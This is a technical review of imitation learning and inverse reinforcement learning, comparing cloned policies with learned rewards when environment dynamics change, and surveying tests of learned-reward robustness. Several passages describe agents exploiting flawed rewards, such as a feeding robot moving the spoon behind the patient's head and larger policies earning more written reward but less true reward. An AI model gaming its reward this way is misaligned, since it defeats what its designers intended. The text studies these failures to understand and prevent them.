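Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Learning from Demonstrations* (2013), asked whether estimating a reward is worth the effort, and noted that hardly anyone had studied the question. They generated 100 random decision problems, each with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions, and 2 to 5 possible next states for each action. The demonstrator followed the exact optimal policy, and the learners saw a single run of 50 to 500 steps. One learner cloned the policy. Two others inferred a reward with IRL algorithms and then planned with full knowledge of the dynamics.

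The experiment was repeated with three kinds of reward. A dense reward gave each combination of state and action its own random value. A sparse reward was zero for at least 98% of combinations. A state-only reward did not depend on the action. With the dynamics unchanged, cloning did best under the dense reward once it had enough data, and IRL did best under the state-only reward.

To test transfer, Piot and colleagues gave each problem 50 new sets of dynamics, in which every action could lead to the same states as before but with different probabilities. They also scored an exact copy of the demonstrator's old policy, to show how well cloning could do with unlimited data. Under the dense reward, the exact copy lost little performance, and cloning remained a better choice than IRL. Under the sparse reward, the IRL learners beat the exact copy once they had enough demonstrations, and they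 needed fewer demonstrations to do so under the state-only reward.

The exact copy shows that the clone did not lose only because it was badly trained. But the copied policy did not use information about the dynamics, while the planners used the exact new odds. Piot and colleagues conclude that no policy-copying algorithm could match IRL's stability here, but this is true only of policies that get no information about the change. They also tested only fairly gentle changes. Their design excludes changes that make a place unreachable, such as locking a door.

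### Why the horizon matters

Piot and colleagues explain the pattern by how far ahead the demonstrator has to look. If every square of a floor has coins of different values, a good policy mostly picks up the best coin within reach, and it will still do so if the floor becomes slippery. If the only reward is a charging point at the far end of the building, a move is good only because of where it leads, so changing where moves lead can change the best move almost anywhere.

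The horizon also appears in their error bound for cloning when the dynamics stay the same. Let $\varepsilon_C$ be the probability that the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's, measured over the states the demonstrator visits in the long run. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, the clone's average loss satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi_E}(s)-V^{\pi_C}(s)\big]\;\le\;\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_C$$

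where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\pi_C$ the clone's. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that count. It enters once because a single wrong action can spoil everything that follows, and again because every step is another chance to make one. With $R_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a 1 percent error rate, the clone loses at most 2, out of a largest possible difference of 20. With $\gamma=0.99$, which they used in the simulations, the bound is 200. No two policies can differ by more than 200 there, so the guarantee is empty.

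Piot and colleagues compared this with a bound for one of their IRL algorithms, which has an extra error term and a less favorable constant, and concluded that in theory estimating a reward only adds errors. But the two bounds measure different things, and neither covers a change in dynamics. The IRL bound limits how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal under the *learned* reward, whereas the cloning bound limits the loss of true reward.

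### How adversarial IRL works

Random problems with 100 states are small enough to solve exactly. For a simulated robot with continuous joint angles, the learner needs neural networks and must learn the dynamics from experience. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced the best-known method for this setting, usually called AIRL.

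AIRL trains a policy and a classifier, called the discriminator, against each other. In each round, the current policy acts in the source environment and the program records what happened. The discriminator then learns to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the policy's. It has a particular form:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s')+\pi(a|s)}$$

Here $D$ is the estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator, $\pi$ is the current policy, and $f$ is a neural network. The policy then trains by reinforcement learning on the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f-\log\pi(a|s)$. This reward is higher for steps that look more like the demonstrator's. The rounds continue until the discriminator can do no better than chance.

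At that point $D$ is one half everywhere, so $f$ must equal $\log\pi(a|s)$. If the demonstrator takes action L 73 percent of the time and R 27 percent, $f$ is about −0.31 for L and −1.31 for R. This $f$ is the same as Lazzati and Metelli's average reward, and planning with it mostly reproduces the old behavior.

Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward term $g$ and a shaping term built from a second network, $h$:

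$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The shaping term has the form of potential shaping and is meant to capture everything that depends on the source dynamics. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the target for $f$ is $r(s)+\gamma V^*(s')-V^*(s)$. The network $g$ can then learn the true reward and $h$ the value function, each up to a constant. After training, the engineer discards $h$ and keeps $g$.

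This works only if $g$ does not take the action as an input. Otherwise $g$ could represent all of $\log\pi(a|s)$ without $h$, and the discriminator would perform just as well. Fu and colleagues prove that the state-only restriction is sufficient for transfer to all dynamics, provided that the true reward is itself state-only and the source dynamics connect the states in a suitable way. They also prove a converse, that a reward must be state-only to give the right policy under all dynamics. Both proofs concern noisy demonstrators, so the door reward is not a counterexample.

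Simulations tested the theory on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where taking any action in one particular state earned a reward of 1. The version that learned a reward depending only on the state recovered this reward, and planning with it was optimal under new dynamics. The version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than acting at random.

### The moved wall and the disabled legs

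Two larger tests made AIRL well known. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. It had to go round a wall on the left during the demonstrations and on the right in the target environment. In the other, a four-legged simulated robot, the "ant", learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it had to find a different gait.

The comparison methods were GAIL, an adversarial method that learns a policy but no reusable reward, and GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial design for IRL that evaluates whole runs instead of single steps. GAIL's policy ran unchanged in the new environment, while the other methods trained a new policy there with the learned reward. In the maze, GAIL's policy scored −29.9 and the two versions of GAN-GCL scored −40.2 and −41.8. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The ant's average scores over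 five runs were as follows.

| What the ant used after losing two legs | Score |
|---|---|
| GAIL's policy from the source environment | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state and action | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state-only | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward, state-only | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, but it did not move forward with the other methods.

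The comparison with GAIL is of limited use because the AIRL learner trained with the disabled legs and GAIL's policy could not. GAN-GCL is also a weak comparison because it learned badly even before the environment changed. The most useful control is AIRL with a reward that depends on the action. It had the same training in the new environments and still failed in both, so that training alone does not explain why the other version of AIRL succeeded.

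Preventing the reward from depending on the action also lowered AIRL's score when the dynamics stayed the same. On the "half-cheetah", a standard running task, AIRL scored 891.9 with this restriction and 1,839.8 without it. An engineer who doesn't expect the environment to change would therefore choose the unrestricted version, although it transfers worse.

### Trouble repeating the result

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, ran AIRL on the ant using Fu and colleagues' environment code but could not match the reported performance. They instead used the original score of 130.3 in their comparison, alongside 141.1 for their new method and 145.5 for an older one, maximum entropy IRL. (The −29.9 they give for GAIL on the ant is its maze score.) Even without a change of environment, their version of AIRL earned 1 percent of the demonstrator's score or less on three of four standard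 tasks.

Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had partial success with a modified AIRL. The learned reward was good enough to solve the altered maze, though results varied widely between runs. The ant, however, never relearned to walk. Arnob suspects that the leg lengths in the original test happened to suit the original method.

Arnob's results also cast doubt on treating the true reward's score of 315.5 in the table as a ceiling. Fu and colleagues obtained that score with the reinforcement learning algorithm TRPO. Arnob trained the disabled ant on its true reward with a newer algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), and reached 1,089. If the two set-ups score runs in the same way, most of the gap between 315.5 and the best possible score was due to the algorithm. A low score after transfer may therefore mean that the algorithm optimized a good reward poorly.

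Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the failures on using SAC while learning the reward. SAC adds a bonus for varied behavior, with a weight $\alpha$. They prove that AIRL combined with SAC recovers

$$r'(s)=r(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')]-f(s)+\gamma\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi(a'|s')]$$

where $f$ is now an arbitrary function of the state. The last term depends on the policy in the source environment and so ties the reward to the old dynamics. Without the bonus this term disappears. Under a rank condition on the source dynamics, which they concede nobody can check when the dynamics are unknown, the $f$ terms then reduce to a constant as well.

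They recommend learning the reward with PPO, which lacks this bonus, and switching to SAC only in the target environment, where its wide exploration helps. They tested this on five transfers: three between mazes with different walls, one to the disabled ant and one to an ant with legs twice as long. The combination beat a cloned policy in all five and performed nearly as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Learning the reward with SAC gave poor results.

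The explanation is probably incomplete. The proof assumes that the demonstrator maximizes only reward while the learner also gets the bonus, and this mismatch produces the extra term. In Fu and colleagues' theory, both get the same bonus, so the term does not appear. Ni and colleagues also learned their rewards with SAC, from a demonstrator trained with SAC, and those rewards did transfer to the ant. The safest conclusion is that AIRL can recover a transferable reward, but whether it does depends on training details that the theorem about state-only rewards leaves out.

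### A benchmark for changed layouts

With only a maze and an ant, it is hard to tell whether a method is good or just happens to suit the test. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020) responded to this problem. According to its introduction, researchers usually tested imitation on tasks designed for reinforcement learning, and those interested in generalization had to improvise changes such as the ant's missing legs.

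MAGICAL provides several test versions of each of its tasks, and each version randomizes a different aspect of the environment, such as the colors of the objects, how many there are, or the physics. Researchers can therefore tell whether a learner fails because a block is now red or because it now slides further, which they could not learn from a single altered maze. The tasks require similar skills, so a learner can also apply background knowledge from one task to another, for example that objects of different shapes respond differently when grasped.

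The maze and the ant nevertheless remained in use. Zhang and colleagues still built all five of their transfers from them in 2024.

### Choosing where to watch the demonstrator

The studies described so far took all their demonstrations from one source environment. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner observe the demonstrator in several environments and choose which environment comes next. They have in mind a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's friction or weight is easy but each demonstration takes a skilled person's time.

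Their method keeps a running account of what the demonstrations have revealed. For any set of dynamics $P$, it computes a matrix $\mathcal{H}_P$ that measures how strongly the best policy would respond to a small change in each part of the reward. If the policy would not respond at all, as with potential shaping, demonstrations under $P$ can reveal nothing about that part. Adding up the matrices for the demonstrations seen so far gives $\mathcal{H}_k$. The value of watching the demonstrator under $P$ next is the information gain

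$$g_k(P)=\big\lVert \mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\,\mathcal{H}_P\,\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\big\rVert$$

where the norm picks out the largest gain in any direction.

Suppose the reward has two unknown parts, and the learner has 10 units of information about the first and 1 unit about the second. A demonstration on a dry floor would add 2 units about the first part, a gain of 2/10 = 0.2. A demonstration on a wet floor would add only 0.5 units about the second part, but this is a larger gain of 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the learner asks for the wet floor. After three such demonstrations, it has 2.5 units about the second part, and another would bring a gain of 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, the same as one on the dry floor.

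The same quantity limits the loss after transfer. Once the learner has a reasonable first estimate, the loss under $P$ is at most $g_k(P)$ times a factor that does not depend on $P$. So the environment most worth watching is also the one where the learner's policy might do worst. After $n$ demonstrations, the loss in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, however many environments there are. An environment outside that set may add a further loss that more demonstrations cannot reduce, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

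Villin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations of 100 steps, and those that could use several environments had ten. In the "uniformly diverse" sets, a computer search was designed to make all ten environments differ from one another to a similar degree. In the "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some were near-duplicates and others were clearly different. Each score below is the largest loss over 1,000 new dynamics, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 repetitions.

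| Method | Demonstrations from | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | One environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, with its discriminator as the reward | One environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| RIME, a single robust policy | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL | All ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, earlier selection method | Chosen | 3.32 | 16.52 |
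| IRL, in turn at first and then by information gain | Chosen | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, by information gain throughout | Chosen | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With demonstrations from one environment, cloning beat IRL on both kinds of set, even though the IRL learner could plan with the exact new dynamics. This fits Piot and colleagues' result, since the true reward was dense. It also agrees with the proofs, because demonstrations from one environment don't determine the potential shaping.

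On the uniformly diverse sets, the IRL learner's loss fell from 18.18 to 3.15 as it observed ten environments in turn. Variety helped copying almost as much. RIME, which trains one policy to imitate demonstrators under varied dynamics, had a loss of 4.91 without any information about the environment it would face. Replacing ordinary cloning with RIME closed more than four fifths of the gap between cloning and the best IRL method.

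On the arbitrarily diverse sets, by contrast, RIME did worse than ordinary cloning. IRL that cycled through all ten environments had a loss of 19.59, hardly better than a clone trained on only one. Using the selection rule to choose environments reduced the loss to 12.63. Cycling wasted demonstrations on near-duplicates, while the rule concentrated on a few representative environments and the most unusual one.

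Every method did worse after training on the arbitrarily diverse sets, even though these sets were much more varied by the second principal angle, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's measure of useful variety (0.57 radians on average, compared with 0.03). This may be because Villin and colleagues built the sets with a search that altered environments partly by redirecting moves back to the starting state. Those changes could make some states so hard to reach that demonstrations provide little information about them.

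The differences are also small. If the true reward is scaled to the maximum allowed length, acting at random collects roughly 9 over a run, and the clone's worst loss of 0.15 is less than 2 percent of that. A sparse reward would probably make the differences between the methods larger.

Villin and colleagues did test a sparse reward, in mazes with 49 squares and three goals, but did not compare against cloning. With 100 mazes to choose from, the selection rule needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls cut off every goal. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is worth more than another, though a person collecting demonstrations by hand would probably discard the maze.

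The table lacks an important comparison with a cloned policy that takes the dynamics as an input and trains on all ten environments. RIME trains on varied demonstrations but has to use the same policy in every environment, so its results don't show how much a cloned policy would gain by adapting to the dynamics.

### Demonstrators, observations and planning costs

All of these demonstrators were artificial. Piot and colleagues computed theirs exactly, and Fu and colleagues trained theirs on the hidden reward. Villin and colleagues drew their demonstrations from the same noise model that the IRL learner assumes, with the amount of noise known in advance. This match helps IRL more than cloning, because cloning doesn't need a model of why the demonstrator acts as it does.

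Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal. The learner's loss then grows roughly in line with the demonstrator's, and more demonstrations don't eliminate it. The extension requires the mistaken behavior to fit the same reward, close to the true one, in every environment. A demonstrator who overlooks doors in some buildings but not others would violate this condition.

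The learners in the random problems and grid mazes also received their exact state as input. A household robot would have to infer its state from camera images, and a reward network trained on images could tie reward to the color of the wall behind the charging point, an error that cannot occur in a 49-square maze.

Planning took very little computation in the small problems. Villin and colleagues' learner takes 100 steps to update its reward, and each step solves a planning problem for every environment seen so far. With ten environments, an update can therefore require up to 1,000 planning problems. In a 20-state environment, each problem takes about 200,000 arithmetic operations, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

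For the ant, solving a single planning problem takes a long course of reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues report that AIRL needed about 9 million steps in the source environment to learn the reward fully. At 20 steps a second, a physical robot would have to run continuously for more than five days, and it would then still have to train with its new legs.

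## Tests that optimize a learned reward in a new environment

To test their learned reward on the disabled ant, Fu and colleagues froze the reward, trained a new policy on it and scored that policy by the true reward. This procedure works for any learned reward. Freezing makes the test harder because the optimizer can exploit a mistake in the reward for as long as training lasts. When the policy and the reward are learned together, new data can correct a mistake soon after the policy starts to exploit it. Some rewards that look accurate fail this test even when the environment stays the same.

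### Why an accurate reward can fail

Checking a learned reward on data held back from training takes much less work than optimizing it in a new environment. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this check guarantees accuracy only on data of the same kind, and that optimizing the reward changes which states the agent visits. Demonstrations mostly show sensible behavior, but an optimizer searches for the highest score anywhere, including in states where the reward is little more than a guess.

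Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can have a small error on the data and still make a bad policy optimal. They define the error of a learned reward $\hat r$ as its average distance from the true reward $r$ over the data, divided by the range of $r$. A policy's regret is how far its expected return under $r$ falls below the best policy's, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies. Suppose a policy has a regret of at least $L$, and the state-action pairs it visits make up less than a share $\epsilon$ of the data. Then some reward with an error of at most $\epsilon$ makes that policy optimal.

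The proof constructs the reward by taking the true reward and raising it to its maximum on every state-action pair the bad policy visits. The error on the data is small because the data hardly cover those pairs. The bad policy collects the maximum reward at every step, so no other policy can score higher. For example, if turning into a cupboard and waiting there accounts for 0.5 percent of the robot's data, a reward can be exactly right on the other 99.5 percent and still make waiting in the cupboard the best plan.

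The same paper shows that a low enough error does guarantee low regret if every state-action pair has some probability of appearing in the data. But the required error can be extremely small. With 10,000 equally common pairs and $\gamma = 0.9$, a simple version of the argument requires an average error of at most five millionths of the reward's range to keep regret below a tenth of the largest conceivable total reward.

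The theorem proves that these rewards exist, not that training will find them.

### Retraining from scratch

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) looked for such failures in small simulations. They learned rewards from preferences instead of demonstrations. A simulated judge compared pairs of short clips, and a network learned to give the clip the judge preferred a higher total reward. They note that comparisons usually reveal more about a reward than demonstrations do, so this should have made the problem easier.

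On the half-cheetah running task, the judge made 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips. McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first policy trained while it supplied the clips, up to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five fresh policies on each. Longer training produced a better first policy but worse fresh ones. With 8 million steps, most of the clips showed good running, and few showed how to get from flailing to running. A fresh policy starts by flailing, so the reward probably gave it poor guidance on how to start running.

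In a second experiment, an agent had to stay in the inner half of a 20-by-20 grid. The clips rarely showed the outer half, and the reward network sometimes mistakenly gave squares there very high scores. Some new policies did better than the original, but almost as many earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward networks removed these failures because the networks made different errors.

Learned rewards do not always fail when used to train a new policy. The effect of training length did not appear in a simpler 10-by-10 grid, and new policies trained on rewards that Ni and colleagues learned by IRL reached the demonstrator's level. But McKinney and colleagues did not change the environment, so passing their test is only a minimum requirement for transfer.

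### Rewards that use the wrong feature

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave their learner a large dataset of 52,326 comparisons on each of three simulated robot tasks. They trained policies for a million steps on the learned reward and, separately, on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
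|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one, so the optimizer did not cause the failure. In the feeding task, the bad policy scored 277 and the good one scored 124.

Nearly all the feeding runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward network therefore learned to use the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions instead of the distance between them, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth. The robot trained on this reward moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to correlate with slightly higher reward in the data, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun.

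Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped with reaching. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was one the true reward needs. Accuracy was a poor guide throughout, since some models at 99.5 percent led to worse behavior than others at 98.5 percent. (The number of comparisons may also overstate the variety of the data: 324 runs are enough to form 52,326 pairs.)

Errors in a learned reward can also be harmless. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, learned rewards from an expert's runs in small grids and found that some gave distorted values in a changed grid but still produced a good policy. A reward only has to lead the policy to the right choices, so researchers test it by training a policy on it in the new environment.

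### What newer tests add

More recently, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, applied the retraining test to human-written rewards that a program had corrected. In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward and collects preferences between that policy's runs and those of a fixed reference policy. It then learns a correction, mainly by lowering the reward for steps whose original reward was too high.

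New policies trained on the repaired rewards came close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and glucose monitoring. The method collects data on the behavior the optimizer produces, and the reference policy keeps other behavior in the data. Even a random reference policy worked about equally well, which fits McKinney and colleagues' suspicion that it is a bad idea to learn a reward from a narrow set of good runs.

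However, the glucose policy got worse with much longer training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for about as many steps as the repair used. This advice is hard to follow when the environment changes, because a robot with a new body may need far more steps. Their test also used simulated preferences and kept the environment the same.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids retraining because its tasks are too long and expensive. It instead checks whether the learned and true rewards rank a set of runs in the same order, and requires that set to be large and diverse. Tien and colleagues' results show why diversity matters. Their learned rewards also ranked new runs well, but those runs came from the same kind of behavior as the training runs. Reward models for language models have the same problem, and *Factored Causal Representation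 Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) names response length as one of the misleading features.

### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Another way to avoid retraining is to calculate a distance between the learned reward and the true one. Subtracting one from the other would include differences that come only from potential shaping, so a useful distance must remove the shaping first.

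EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this by replacing each reward with

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ an action, all drawn independently. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 when they agree perfectly and 1 when they are opposites.

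Suppose there are two squares, A and B, and the true reward is zero everywhere. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 10$, the shaped reward is 9 for moving from A to B, −10 for moving back, 0 for staying in A and −1 for staying in B. If all four moves are equally likely in the calculation, the adjusted reward for moving from A to B is $9 - 4.95 - 4.5 + 0.45 = 0$, which matches the true reward.

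Now suppose the agent can never stay in A. A learned reward might give that move any value, say 20, because no data contradict it. EPIC still includes that value in its averages, so the adjusted reward for moving from A to B becomes −14.5, which doesn't reflect how the agent would behave.

In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues therefore draw the next states from a model of the environment, so their distance, DARD, mostly uses moves that can happen. They tested it on a simulated arm that had to reach a target, and also trained a policy on each reward. The distances below use data from random actions.

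| Reward | DARD | EPIC | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped true reward, random values for impossible moves | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Learned from numerical rewards | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The reward learned from preferences has a smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than the reward learned from numbers, although its policy earned less than half as much. DARD distance ranks the two correctly, but it rises only from 0.050 to 0.064 while the return falls from 82 to 33, so it is a poor guide to how much return is lost.

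DARD has a more serious limitation for transfer because it assumes that the dynamics will stay about the same. EPIC, by contrast, includes impossible moves because they might become possible. For cases where the new dynamics are known, Skalse and colleagues propose calculating the distance in the target environment. This is sensible, but it requires the true reward there, or at least a trusted substitute.

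DARD can also miss differences between rewards that show up only in rare events. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of two driving rewards that differ only in how they score collisions. If neither the data nor the model of the environment includes a collision, DARD can treat the rewards as equivalent. DARD is also unreliable when time steps are very short, because all the moves it compares have nearly the same reward and small errors dominate.

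Skalse and colleagues' own distances, called STARC, come with a guarantee. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total true reward. If the learned reward scores $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,d(r,\hat r)$$

where $d$ is the distance and $U$ a constant for the environment. A small enough distance therefore rules out a large loss, however the agent optimizes. A matching lower bound ensures that a large distance always reflects a real disagreement about some pair of policies. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random 32-state problems, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

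The guarantee covers finite environments and exact calculations. In a continuous arm task, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. They estimated a distance of about 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, which should have been 0. Their estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward, so they ranked the three rewards correctly even though the values were inaccurate.

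More data would help, but some moves are hard to sample. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) notes that an agent on a 10-by-10 grid that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of the 10,000 or more moves between squares. The paper adjusts the averages in EPIC to account for the missing moves, but no adjustment can reveal what the reward should be for an important event that nobody has observed.

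### The robot and the lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers rewards that leave out something the robot later encounters. In its example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer doesn't think of lava, so the reward doesn't penalize it. If the robot later encounters lava on the shortest route and optimizes the reward as written, it will drive into the lava.

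Their robot instead treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. It assumes only that the reward leads to good behavior in the environment for which the designer wrote it. If $w$ is a possible set of true weights and $\tilde w$ the written one, the robot calculates

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ contains the feature totals that the written reward produces in the training environment, such as the number of grass squares crossed. $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and $Z(w)$ adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done. Because the training environment has no lava, the lava total is zero under every written reward. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the fraction, and the robot stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

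Suppose the robot earns 10 for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one lava square, and the route around the lava takes eight. The robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −20, 0 and 20.

| How the robot plans | Direct route | Way round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward, lava weight 0 | 6 | 2 | Direct |
| Average over the three weights | 6 | 2 | Direct |
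| Worst of the three weights | −14 | 2 | Way round |

Planning with the average reward ignores uncertainty about the reward weights, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also had the robot plan for the worst plausible weights at each step.

In the simulations, the training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps included 5 percent lava. The cautious robot avoided lava much more reliably than the literal one, even when it had no lava sensor and had to work from 50 raw measurements. Results were worse when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target. The only measure was how often the robot touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have got a perfect score.

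### Is it enough to keep many possible rewards?

A designer could build a robot that never commits to one reward. The lava robot shows that this can work, but that robot would also have avoided the unfamiliar squares if they had contained gold.

The true reward must also be among those the robot considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of them. Probably no set of weights describes what the designer wants, so the robot can be uncertain among many rewards that are all wrong.

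A robot that plans for the worst case also needs a baseline to compare plans against, because adding a constant to a feature can change which plan has the best worst case, even though it doesn't affect ordinary planning. The baseline that worked best in their trials was the feature totals from training, which leads the robot to produce similar totals when it is unsure. This is close to copying, the same result that Lazzati and Metelli reached by averaging over the feasible set.

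Averaging several reward networks is an alternative that takes fewer resources. It worked in McKinney and colleagues' grid because the networks' errors were independent. But in the feeding task, the spoon would approach from the front in every network's training data, so all of them could learn the same wrong rule. Tien and colleagues instead penalized the policy for leaving the familiar data, and performance got even worse because the optimizer exploited the penalty.

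Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer questions. Asking would be a more convincing remedy than caution alone, because an answer about lava would give the robot the missing information. However, someone has to be available to answer.

### Aimless and purposeful failures

A cloned policy has no goal to guide it in an unfamiliar state, so it might repeat a movement or wander. An optimizer with the wrong reward can still plan well, but toward the wrong target. This second failure is potentially more dangerous because a better optimizer can do more damage.

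Some of the evidence fits this picture. The feeding robot moved its spoon purposefully to the wrong place, and GAIL's copied policy made no progress with the disabled ant. The glucose policy became worse with more training. McKinney and colleagues also cite Pan and colleagues, who found that with hand-written rewards, larger policy networks sometimes earned more of the written reward and less of the true one.

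Other studies make the contrast less clear. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot trained by imitation to take a book from a shelf, pulling it vertically or horizontally depending on whether another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, a white background usually went with horizontal pulls. When tested with a white background, the robot succeeded only 44 percent of the time. It often made a definite, well-executed horizontal pull in the wrong situation, causing the upper book to fall. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised success to 84 percent without inferring a reward.

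Training on a correct reward does not prevent such errors either. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes reinforcement learning agents whose habits fail when they leave their usual routes. In the game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training, agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin (*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, 2024). Optimizers can also fail without pursuing a clear wrong goal. The fresh half-cheetah policies probably did badly because their reward gave them too little guidance.

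None of these experiments put a clone and an optimizer in the same unfamiliar states and compared how they failed. Behavior in a single state may not distinguish them. At the locked door, the clone and the planner with the door reward act alike. If someone moved them both into the corridor, the planner would walk back to the door, while the clone would have no example to follow.

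## Imitation algorithms that correct for different dynamics

A learner can also copy the demonstrator's path but choose its own actions to follow it. Suppose a 10-kilogram cart pushes with 20 newtons and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. A 20-kilogram cart that copies this push accelerates half as fast and falls behind. To keep up, it must push with 40 newtons. The learner can calculate this force without knowing the demonstrator's goal, as long as it has a model of how its own body responds to force.

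But the heavier cart's motors might deliver only 30 newtons. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation from states alone, explains that differences in friction or motor strength can leave the learner with no action that leads to the demonstrator's next state. Most methods that follow a path have some version of this problem.

### Finding the learner's own action

An *inverse dynamics model* takes the current state and a desired next state, and returns an action that leads from one to the other. Christiano, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*, used such a model to adapt policies from a simulator to a robot. At each step, their program simulates the result of the original policy's action and then looks for an action that gives the robot the same result:

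$$\hat{s}' = T\big(s,\pi_{\text{source}}(s)\big), \qquad a = g(s,\hat{s}')$$

Here $T$ is the simulator's dynamics and $g$ is the inverse model, a neural network trained on the robot's own movements. For the heavier cart, the policy outputs 20 newtons, the simulator predicts the resulting speed, and $g$ returns 40 newtons.

In a simulation with moderate motor noise, a humanoid needed 15,000 to 20,000 practice steps to reach three quarters of the original policy's score. Learning from scratch took about 70 million. (The smaller figure leaves out the training of the original policy, but practice in a simulator is cheap.)

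Christiano and colleagues also had a real robot arm swing back and forth while a bungee cord pulled on it. The arm strayed from the simulated path by an average of 3.72 percent, compared with 4.49 percent with a standard controller. This modest gain shows only that the arm followed the path more closely. The method assumes that the path is still worth following and that the simulated and real robots have the same powered joints.

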